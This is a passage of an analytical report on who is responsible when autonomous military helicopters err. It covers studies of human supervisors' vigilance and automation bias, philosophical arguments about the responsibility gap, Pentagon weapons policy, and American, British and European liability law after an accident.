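There has been evidence since the 1940s that people monitor badly. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth investigated why wartime radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in one-second steps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second.

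Reliable automation makes the problem worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft, manage its fuel, and watch for failures in an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Those who only had to monitor the system caught nearly all of them. People evidently move their attention away from whatever usually works, which is sensible when they have several tasks but makes them more likely to miss a rare failure.

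*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who did not. Both groups had the same gauges in a simple flight simulator. On six occasions the aid failed to report something that the gauges showed. Students without the aid responded correctly 97 per cent of the time, and those with it 59 per cent.

Experienced airline pilots have made similar mistakes, so the problem isn't limited to students. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false automated fire warning, although other instruments contradicted it. Hobbs and Li note that people generally assume at first that automation is perfect, and may rely on it more when they have too much to do. They also recommend putting a human on the loop where people may be too slow to approve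 each action. That is a good reason to let software act first, but the supervisor may also be too slow to correct it.

A supervisor needs time as well as attention to take over. In the driving simulator study *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a request that was not urgent. A helicopter flying at 20 knots covers about 34 feet per second, so it would travel between 65 and 870 feet in that time. Most people would react faster in an emergency, but a supervisor may receive no request to take over.

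Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with the mental skills a supervisor needs most, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the automation and recognising an instrument failure.

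These results bear directly on risk acceptance. The imaginary H-60 that chose a dangerous spot once in 500 landings had a rollover risk of 1 in 50,000 because a pilot caught 99 of every 100 mistakes. If a supervisor caught only a third of them, like the volunteers with the constantly reliable system, the risk per landing would be:

1/500 × 2/3 = 1/750

The Pentagon's matrix then rates the hazard as high instead of serious, and the decision goes to the service's head of acquisition. A figure from a laboratory task doesn't belong in a safety analysis for helicopters. But the real figure could be worse, because the engine would fail much less often than the laboratory system. At four landings a day, a supervisor would see a dangerous choice about once every four months.

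In the TALOS flights, however, the safety pilot caught both encounters with trees. But that pilot was on board, had only one aircraft to watch, was a professional test pilot and knew that the software was experimental. A programme that claims someone on the ground will catch 99 faults in 100, even after months without incident, ought to measure that person's performance by inserting faults without warning.

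Adding a supervisor can also create new ways to fail. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of American workshops, warns of this where software and people share decisions and hand control to each other. In a helicopter, for example, the supervisor might think the software is breaking off an approach while the software is waiting for the supervisor to confirm it.

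### One person and several aircraft

Much of the saving from uncrewed aircraft comes from having one person supervise several. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) describes an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight, supervising 8, 12 or 16 at once. With 16, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance begins to fall sharply once a person is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

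Engineers sometimes estimate how many vehicles one person can handle from how long each can be left alone. If a vehicle can safely go without attention for a time *N* and then needs attention for a time *I*, the maximum is:

number of vehicles = (*N* + *I*)/*I*

If each aircraft can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise at most ten. Supervising ten would leave no free time, and the 70 per cent threshold would reduce the number to seven.

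Averages hide the most dangerous moments, however. Suppose that one person watches 12 drones, each of which needs help for one minute an hour at random times. The supervisor is busy for only 20 per cent of the time, which sounds comfortable. Yet the chance that at least two drones need help in any given minute is:

1 − (59/60)¹² − 12 × (1/60) × (59/60)¹¹ ≈ 1.6 per cent

That comes to about eight minutes in an eight-hour shift, and a thunderstorm could affect all 12 drones at once. If the supervisor saves one drone and another crashes, it is hard to say what the supervisor should have done differently. The manufacturer and the operating organisation decided how many drones one person would watch, so they have more to explain.

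### Twenty-seven people and an AI pilot

A supervisor might do better inside the aircraft, even without being a pilot. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence, Surveillance*, put 27 people in a flight simulator with an AI pilot. Twenty-two had no flight experience, four had flown for less than ten hours and one held a private pilot's licence. In the scenario, the military had lost its satellite links to remotely piloted aircraft and was sending newly recruited intelligence analysts out on autonomous ones. The participants had to identify every ship in an area quickly without flying over armed enemy ships.

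Each participant flew eight missions, which combined four versions of the AI pilot with two workloads, 10 ships or 20. The first version flew an automatic search pattern and accepted every route change the participant requested. The second could refuse changes. The third used run time assurance to steer around armed ships even if the participant did nothing. When asked, the fourth suggested better search patterns, which the participant could accept or veto.

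With more ships, participants had more work and understood the situation less well. At the higher workload, they understood it best with the version that made them review its suggestions. Run time assurance reduced damage to the aircraft and received higher ratings, although missions took longer. Participants became frustrated when the AI pilot changed their routes without explaining why.

This suggests a trade-off for anyone deciding whom to blame. Asking people to approve decisions keeps them informed enough to answer for them, but automatic intervention may protect the aircraft better. The study examined cooperation with an AI pilot that worked, so it doesn't show whether someone with minimal training could rescue an aircraft after the AI pilot had failed. The National Guard sergeant who commanded a Black Hawk from a tablet in 2025 showed that such a person can run a mission, but holding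 the sergeant responsible for a badly chosen landing site would require much more evidence.

### How observers divide the blame

If people naturally blame the nearest human, supervisors will suffer even under well-written rules. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control of it. When only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than they otherwise would. Accidents under supervision usually involve errors by both, since the software makes a mistake and the supervisor fails to correct it.

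Other experiments complicate this finding. In *Attributing Blame to Robots* (Furlough, Stokes and Gillan, 2021), people read about failures by teams of humans and robots. They generally blamed the humans most, but they blamed autonomous robots almost as much. *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found the opposite bias, with people blaming the automation and its makers more than the human driver.

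Political scientist James Igoe Walsh studied accountability further up the hierarchy in *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015). His survey respondents still held military and political leaders accountable when an autonomous weapon went wrong, and also blamed its designers and programmers.

The moral crumple zone is therefore a real danger but not inevitable. All four studies asked members of the public or students to judge short stories, whereas an accident board has months to examine records and interview witnesses. The wording of the story seems to affect people's judgements a good deal, which is a reason to be careful about the first account that an operating organisation or manufacturer gives after a crash.

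### The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers think that the search for a responsible person may fail altogether. Andreas Matthias (2004) set out the problem in *The Responsibility Gap*, which concerns machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person could know enough about what would cause it and had enough control over it.
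2. A learning machine acts on rules that it has acquired through experience, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control what it will do.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility in their place.
4. Some of the harm that such machines do will therefore be harm for which nobody can fairly answer.

Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He considered three candidates for responsibility and rejected them all. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and if so, they can hardly be blamed when it does. The commander's orders do not determine the weapon's choices, and they influence those choices less as the weapon becomes more autonomous. The weapon itself cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow added that a just war requires someone to answer for the people killed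 in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

The second premise fits some decision engines better than others. Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning in use, whereas aviation regulators favour networks that have finished learning before they fly. Engineers still can't list everything a finished network will do, but they can test it knowing that it will not change. They may also be able to estimate how often it fails without predicting the next failure, much as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones.

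Sparrow's extra premise is also harder to apply to flight safety. He was concerned with deliberate killing, whereas aviation has always had some accidents that were nobody's fault. If an unforeseeable gust rolls a helicopter over, people don't insist that someone is to blame. The responsibility gap would be more disturbing if software regularly made choices that would count as negligence in a pilot and no one had to answer for them.

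### Answering for the decision to deploy

One reply is that commanders are responsible for deploying a machine they know is unpredictable. Marcus Schulzke makes this part of his case in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). Commanders decide where and under what restrictions a weapon operates, so they share responsibility with its developers. Sparrow had considered the comparison with artillery, which sometimes misses. An officer who orders a bombardment accepts that risk, but Sparrow doubted that it was fair to hold the officer responsible once the weapon chose its own targets.

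Artillery is quite a good comparison for the person who signs a risk acceptance. Suppose an official accepts a 1 in 5,000 chance of a rollover per landing, and the helicopter rolls over on its 3,000th landing. The official could not have known in which field the rollover would happen, but knew that one would probably happen eventually, so it is fair to hold the official responsible for taking that chance.

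Two officials who approve identical helicopters on identical evidence have made equally good or bad decisions, even if only one helicopter crashes. Members of an accident inquiry may find this hard to accept. Philosophers call the difference in how people judge the two officials moral luck. A fair inquiry would assess the decision on the evidence available when it was signed. It would also be fair to criticise a reckless approval before anyone had been hurt.

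### Control without a hand on the controls

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) reply that designers can prevent a gap by building in "meaningful human control". Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gives two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their moral responsibility for it.

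TALOS failed the tracking condition when it treated the Marines' sandbag markers as obstacles. The Nimrod's safety case failed the tracing condition because no one involved properly understood the danger.

Neither condition requires somebody to watch the aircraft. A helicopter could in principle meet both with nobody on the loop, and could fail both despite having an inattentive supervisor with an emergency button. The account is therefore a better guide to fairness than counting the people on the loop. It is less useful to an official who needs a threshold, because a system can track human reasons more or less well and the theory does not specify how well is good enough.

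### Taking responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggest a more direct solution in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. A person of sufficiently high rank could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does, even without any other causal connection to its actions. This looks much like a risk acceptance, but an official who signs one now accepts stated hazards, whereas Champagne and Tonkens propose something closer to open-ended responsibility.

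The proposal works well for accountability. An official can promise to explain what went wrong with a decision engine and see that someone fixes it, just as a minister can promise to answer to parliament for a department's failures without having caused them. The prospect of appearing in public after a failure might also make the official read the evidence more carefully.

A promise to take responsibility would not make an official guilty of deception if engineers had hidden a failed test from them. Officials who volunteer for blame could also make it easier for everyone else to avoid it. They would then become moral crumple zones, people who take the blame for failures they had little control over. Agreement is also hardly voluntary when an official gives it because refusing would end their career.

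### No special gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap. He points out that people hold each other responsible in different ways, such as demanding an explanation, criticising someone's character or imposing a penalty, and that they adapt these practices to each case. They can still demand reasons from the organisations behind a machine, and correct or withdraw the machine itself.

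Tigard's reply suits aviation, which already investigates accidents to find causes as well as culprits. After the Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout in 2010, it found a software fault and corrected it, a good response that didn't require finding someone to blame. But flexible practices can also go wrong. Blaming a flight coordinator for a crash they could not have prevented is one way of adapting to a machine that cannot take the blame, so someone still has to judge which adaptations are fair.

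Together, these replies close most of the responsibility gap when the risk acceptance is properly documented, but not when the signature is only a formality. The signatory is responsible for the decision to deploy, and the engineers are responsible for their evidence. Perhaps nobody is to blame for the choice of one particular field, but that is tolerable if the earlier decisions were sound.

### What the signatory must know, refuse and change

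An official needs an estimate of how often the engine chooses badly, a realistic range for that estimate, and a list of conditions that the tests left out, but doesn't need to understand the numbers inside the neural network. For example, an official who is told about TALOS's 79 successful landings should also be told that they could not rule out an accident rate of nearly 4 per cent. The official should also know how much of the claimed safety depends on a supervisor, and whether anyone has measured how many mistakes that supervisor catches.

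Most of the blame shifts to the engineers if they conceal a weakness, but it stays with the official if he or she never asked an obvious question. Sometimes nobody will know the failure rate. The official can still fairly answer for going ahead, because he or she chose to let people fly without knowing it.

Holding the official responsible is also fair only if the official can refuse. Anyone in the American hierarchy can formally decline to accept a risk, but whether they can in practice depends on what happens to people who do. The Pentagon's promise to reward managers whose risks succeed puts pressure on an official to accept a risk they think is a bad one. If the official refuses and a superior finds someone more willing, the superior should share the blame. The coordinator at the control station must be able to refuse too. A coordinator who isn't allowed to ground a drone, or turn down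 a shift with too many drones, has little authority over the risks they are responsible for.

A signatory should be able to set conditions, such as requiring a better monitor, restricting the engine to open ground or limiting each supervisor to two helicopters, because the power to refuse is not much use on its own. After signing, he or she needs reports of near misses and the power to withdraw the acceptance. An American acquisition official may have moved to another job before the first report arrives. It would then be unfair to blame the official for failing to act on it, though the organisation could fairly be blamed if it had left nobody in charge of reading the reports. A British duty holder can stop the flying at once, and so has less excuse for letting a known problem continue.

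A supervisor overseeing six helicopters might miss a dangerous landing while helping another aircraft. If the official who accepted the risk relied on an untested assumption that supervisors catch 99 mistakes in 100, that official and the engineers who supplied the figure are more to blame than the supervisor. If the engineers had measured the figure with six helicopters and the official had set sensible limits, the accident could be nobody's fault, but the service would still owe the victims an explanation.

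### Directive 3000.09 is about weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. The people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and Pentagon personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.

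The directive concerns the use of force and excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover an unarmed tanker or an unarmed supply helicopter that chooses its own landing site. It does cover an armed collaborative combat aircraft, but it requires human judgment for attacking a target, not for choosing a runway. For system safety, the directive refers designers to MIL-STD-882E. Costello and Adams applied the directive's principle of human responsibility to naval airworthiness, but the directive itself does not assign the risk of a bad landing to anyone.

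Its procedures are still a useful comparison. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three very senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Some weapons are exempt, including some supervised ones that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack. If a change to the algorithms or the mission takes a weapon outside what the officials approved, the weapon must go through both reviews again. A decision engine for landing has no such special review, and if engineers rate its risk as medium, a programme manager can accept that risk alone.

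The directive also sets conditions that would make supervision fairer in any aircraft. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop or prompt the operator for further instructions. Pritchett wants something close to this from flight software.

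As of March 2026, the Pentagon had last revised its autonomous weapons policy in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A presidential memorandum that June ordered the Pentagon to update the policy and placed accountability for military AI within the chain of command instead of with outside regulators, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still treated the update as pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since.

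Keeping accountability in the chain of command identifies a responsible institution, but the person who answers for a decision may not be the one who made it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were discussing military targets, but a supervisor with two seconds to approve a landing would have the same difficulty.

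Congress may make the rules for weapons more specific. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, which it finished in June, would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. It would also require records of how the weapon selected its targets, and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Someone asked to sign for a landing engine would benefit from a similar record. Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational test office would check that these weapons work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

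## Who pays, and who can be punished, after an accident?

A signed risk acceptance records who in an organisation decided to take a risk, but it doesn't determine who is liable in court. The victim of an accident never agreed to the document, and a judge will apply the law of negligence, product liability or government immunity instead of MIL-STD-882E. The victim's lawyer can still use the signature to argue that the organisation knew its software might hurt someone, and the defence can use it to argue that somebody senior weighed the danger carefully.

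The outcome depends heavily on who the victim is. Suppose an uncrewed H-60 is delivering supplies to a field, with no human controlling or supervising it. Its cameras clearly record a person kneeling in the long grass, but the decision engine classifies the person as a shrub, and the helicopter lands on them and crushes both their legs. Every component has worked as designed. An acquisition official had accepted the risk, the airworthiness office had issued a clearance, and a commander had ordered the flight.

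### A Marine in the landing zone

If the victim is a Marine who was waiting for the supplies, he or she cannot sue the US government. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue the government only with its consent. Congress consented to many accident claims in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, but in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court excluded service members' injuries that are "incident to service". Lieutenant Rudolph Feres had died in a barracks fire, and his executor alleged that a defective heating system caused it and that the Army should have known about the defect.

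Waiting for a military supply helicopter is plainly incident to service, and showing that a civilian had made the mistake wouldn't help the Marine. In *United States v. Johnson* (1987), civilian FAA controllers were guiding a Coast Guard helicopter through bad weather during a rescue in Hawaii when it flew into a mountain. The Court held that the pilot's widow could not sue. The same rule would apply if a civilian engineer at NAVAIR had misread the test data.

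The Marine receives medical care and disability payments instead. If the Marine dies, the family receives $100,000, any life insurance and usually a monthly allowance. Nobody has to prove fault, so the money should arrive much sooner than damages would. But disability payments compensate for reduced earning power, not for pain, and no engineer has to explain the software in court. Justice Clarence Thomas has repeatedly urged the Court to reconsider *Feres*, so far without success.

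A British marine could sue the Ministry of Defence, because Parliament ended the armed forces' general immunity from such claims in 1987. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court let claims proceed over the equipment of soldiers killed in Iraq. The ministry still has combat immunity for decisions in battle, but it could hardly claim that immunity for a delivery during an exercise.

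### Suing the company that made the software

*Feres* protects the government but not its suppliers, so the American Marine can sue the maker of the decision engine. The maker will probably rely on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). In that case, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), a Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash during training. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, although the government's contract required one that opened outwards. Sikorsky, which was then part of United Technologies and is now the developer of MATRIX, built the helicopter.

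The Court reasoned that the government is immune from claims about its choice of a military design, and that a claim against the company for the same choice would undermine that immunity, since contractors would raise their prices to cover the cost. A maker therefore has a defence against a claim about a design if it meets three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
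- The equipment conformed to them.
- The maker warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A maker that fails to meet these requirements may have to pay all the damages. In *Stencel Aero Engineering v. United States* (1977), a pilot hurt by a faulty ejection system sued its manufacturer, which then sought reimbursement from the government. The Supreme Court refused because the government would otherwise pay indirectly for claims that service members could not bring against it directly. The maker of a decision engine would be in the same position, even if the Navy's own choices had contributed to the accident.

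### Can a specification be precise about choices nobody foresaw?

A precise specification is possible if the engine follows explicit rules. The contract for TALOS, the landing software tested in 2017 and 2018, set figures for slopes and distances from obstacles. Suppose the Navy had told a maker to have the software ignore anything less than 11 inches high, and the helicopter landed on someone lying flat. The maker would have a strong defence if it had implemented the rule as ordered and warned the Navy about it, because the Navy had chosen the rule that caused the injury.

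At the other extreme, a contract might require only that the engine "select a safe landing site". In *Boyle*, the Court considered the similar example of a government contract that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not how to build the unit. The maker can satisfy both the contract and any state law that requires a safety feature, so it has no special defence. A maker free to design and train its own network would probably have none either.

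The hardest case is a network that the Navy approves in its final form. Its numbers are all fixed, so in one sense no specification could be more precise, but no reviewer could have found in them a decision to treat a kneeling person as a shrub. *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989) concerned the deaths of five Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber. Navy officials had signed the drawings, but a federal appeals court held that a signature without a substantive review was not approval. On that reasoning, signing for ten million numbers would not amount to approving each choice that follows from them.

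The maker's best reply is that the Navy approved the uncertainty when it bought the network. Its officials knew that nobody could list the network's choices in advance, and they had studied its error rate. Anyone who claimed that the error rate should have been lower would then be challenging the government's decision.

That defence ought to succeed if the Navy had considered a thermal camera and rejected it as too heavy, and the Marine argues that the helicopter needed one. It ought to fail if the Marine argues that the maker trained the network on too few pictures of kneeling people, and the Navy had never considered the matter, because the maker made that choice alone. No court appears to have decided how the defence applies to learned software.

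Whether the equipment conformed also depends on the wording of the contract. An engine that lands on a person breaches a requirement never to do so, but it may still meet a requirement to detect 99.9 per cent of people.

The duty to warn gives the maker a good reason to disclose bad test results, because a company that conceals a known danger loses its defence. But the duty covers only dangers the maker knows about, so a company that ran fewer tests would have less to disclose. The Navy can prevent this by specifying the tests in the contract.

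### Companies that fly for the military

Some contractors run operations for the military as well as selling it equipment. Their legal position changed on 22 April 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor*. The case arose from a 2016 suicide bombing that killed five people at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, an American company that provided services at the base. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him, and that he had made the bomb on the base with tools he didn't need for his job. Winston Hencely, a soldier, confronted the bomber and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. He sued Fluor under state law.

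Lower courts had dismissed Hencely's claim against Fluor because it arose from combat activities under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that this was not enough to bar the claim, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that state courts should not judge security on a base in a war zone, where the military had chosen to employ local people despite the danger. The majority allowed the claim to continue but did not find Fluor liable.

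Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the result as replacing a categorical rule with an inquiry into the particular conduct. Suppose the Navy has told a contractor flying uncrewed supply helicopters in a war zone to confirm by radio that each landing zone is clear. If the contractor's staff skip the call and a helicopter lands on a Marine, the contractor can no longer defeat the claim just by showing that the accident happened in a war zone. It would have a much better defence if a Navy officer had ordered it to land without the call.

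*Hencely* left the three conditions of *Boyle* in place, but the majority described the defence narrowly, as protecting a contractor whom the government directed "to do the very thing" that the victim complains about. That wording will help people who sue the makers of learned software, because nobody directs a network to misidentify a person.

### An American farmer and the Navy

If the helicopter hits a farmer in Maryland instead, *Feres* does not apply. The farmer has two years to file a claim with the Navy and can sue if the Navy rejects it or fails to decide within six months. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish.

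The farmer must show that a government employee was negligent, and a decision engine isn't an employee. This would have been simple if a Navy pilot had carelessly landed on someone, and the government would have paid. Without a pilot, the farmer has to look for negligence by the engineers who reviewed the software, the official who accepted its risk or the commander who sent the aircraft out.

Those decisions are much harder to challenge. Under the Act's discretionary function exception, the government is not liable for policy judgments, even bad ones. Under the test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a court asks whether the employee had a choice to make and, if so, whether it was the kind of choice that involves social, economic or political policy. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Court explained that the exception does not cover an official's careless driving on government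 business, because driving takes judgment but not policy judgment. Landing a helicopter is similar, but deciding how much risk to accept from a fleet of uncrewed helicopters, given their cost and military value, looks much more like policy.

The exception has already protected certifiers. In 1973, a lavatory fire on a Varig Boeing 707 killed 123 people near Paris, and the airline and victims' families sued the American government for certifying the aircraft. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the FAA could not be liable for choosing to check manufacturers' work selectively. The Navy could make the same argument about how its reviewers divided their time.

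The exception does not apply when an official breaks a mandatory rule. In *Berkovitz*, a baby had caught polio from a vaccine, and the family alleged that officials had licensed it without the required test data. The Court allowed the claim because the officials had no discretion to ignore the requirement. The farmer would have a better case if NAVAIR had issued the clearance before anyone accepted the risk, if a programme manager had accepted a risk reserved for a more senior official, or if a technician had loaded the wrong version of the software. The signature hierarchy therefore helps a victim's claim only when someone has failed to follow it. Since specific rules make such claims easier to bring, the services also have an unfortunate reason to keep their rules vague.

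State laws that make aircraft owners pay without fault can't be used to sue the federal government for damages. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a North Carolina couple whose house was damaged by a military sonic boom relied on strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. The Supreme Court held that the government had consented to be sued only for negligent or wrongful acts. The Military Claims Act does let the services pay for some harm from distinctively military activities without proof of negligence, but a claimant who is unhappy with a service's offer has little prospect of getting a court to change it.

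The farmer also cannot sue the people who signed. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the government replaces its employees as the defendant when someone sues them for negligence at work. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Court held that employees keep this protection even if the government itself is immune. A signatory is accountable within the Navy but almost never has to pay a victim.

The farmer's remaining option is to sue the maker, but the maker can use the *Boyle* defence against civilians as well as service members. In the worst case, the risk acceptance counts as a policy judgment, which protects the government, and the Navy's approval of the design protects the maker. The farmer could then receive only what the Navy chose to pay. Replacing the pilot with software would have removed the farmer's easiest claim.

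### If a company had been flying

A commercial helicopter in the same field would give the farmer more options. The operating organisation is liable for its employees' negligence at work as well as its own. A traditional way to think about negligence comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* is the reduction in the chance of an accident and *L* is the loss, omitting the precaution is negligent when:

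*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose the engine lands on someone once in 200,000 landings, a supervisor would prevent half of these accidents, and each accident costs $10 million. The supervisor saves an average of $25 per landing (1/400,000 × $10 million). If supervision costs $15 per landing, the company should have paid for it. The probabilities might come from the company's own risk assessment, so a signed acceptance of the risk could help the farmer win. Juries do not usually do this calculation, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same quantities.

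The farmer could also sue the maker for selling a defective product. American states define design defects differently. Florida uses two tests, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and the other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. Most people would expect a helicopter not to land on someone in plain view of its cameras, even though few farmers have any expectations about neural networks. Under the second test, an expert might show that another network, or the same one with a thermal camera, would have recognised the person.

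A few states make aircraft owners or operators liable for injuries on the ground without proof of fault, so victims there avoid most of the dispute over who was to blame. In other states, the victim needs evidence of negligence or a defect.

### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American jury has divided responsibility for a fatal car crash between the driver supervising an automated system and the system's maker. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

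In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible (Insurance Journal, 2026). It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's share of the compensation implies total losses of about $129 million. McGee had already settled with the victims. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict.

The victims' lawyers argued that the car lacked a block on using Autopilot where the crash occurred, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. A decision engine for helicopters could have close equivalents, such as a clearance envelope, which resembles the block, and monitoring of the supervisor's attention. The jury also heard about Tesla's marketing. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes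 a promotional film, later revealed to be staged, that included the statement "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups urged the court to reverse the verdict. They point out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and say that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash. They also argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding others, and will discourage companies from developing such technologies. The best answer to this argument is Tesla's marketing, because a company that encourages drivers to relax has helped create the danger. The argument about the accelerator is stronger, and the court may well take it seriously.

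According to Electrek, a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, and it overlapped with arguments the state attorney general's office later made in the appeal. The bill's sponsor could introduce it again.

A jury might divide the fault differently after a helicopter accident. McGee was a private driver, but a helicopter supervisor would normally be an employee whose employer pays for mistakes at work. The jury's percentages would then mostly determine how two companies split the damages. The operating organisation would also find it harder to claim that an advertisement had misled it, because it would be a professional buyer with manuals and its own engineers. But a maker that had approved one supervisor for six helicopters would have difficulty blaming the supervisor for watching the other five.

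American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, whereas the FAA must approve an aircraft's design before the maker can sell it. That approval may impress a jury, but it doesn't by itself defeat a claim. In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court let a widow pursue a claim over the carburettor in a Cessna, although the FAA had certified the engine.

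### A walker in a European field

Suppose a company's uncrewed helicopter lands on a walker in Europe and crushes their legs. Many European countries impose strict liability for damage on the ground. French law places it on the aircraft's operator. German law places it on the aircraft's keeper and caps what the keeper owes when not at fault. In the United Kingdom it falls on the owner, or on whoever has hired the aircraft for more than 14 days without the owner's crew. The walker has to prove that the helicopter caused the injury but doesn't have to explain what went wrong inside the network, which is a far better starting point than the American farmer's.

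The walker may still want to sue the maker, for example if the operating organisation is bankrupt or the law caps the compensation. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to older products, so for years identical helicopters may fall under different rules.

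A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, or than the law requires. The walker must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the walker has a plausible claim, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
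- The court also presumes a defect if the injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. Landing on a visible person during a routine delivery arguably qualifies.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the walker need only show that a defect or the causal link was likely.

The maker can rebut each presumption. It also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states can restrict or remove this defence. The defence would be weak here, because engineers know that networks can misclassify people in unusual postures and could have tested for it. It would be stronger for a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed. Certification alone doesn't excuse the maker. It would have to show that complying with a legal requirement caused the defect, much as a contractor relying on *Boyle* would have to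 show that the government chose the hatch design.

After the sale, a maker that controls the software's updates can also be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. If the operating organisation substantially modifies the engine on its own, perhaps by retraining it for a new kind of terrain, and puts it back into service, the organisation legally becomes a manufacturer.

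The Florida jury's division of fault would have a different effect under these rules. If a supervisor had also failed to stop the landing, the maker would still owe the walker full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from others. The walker would avoid the risk that one of those at fault cannot pay. Only the walker's own fault could reduce the amount.

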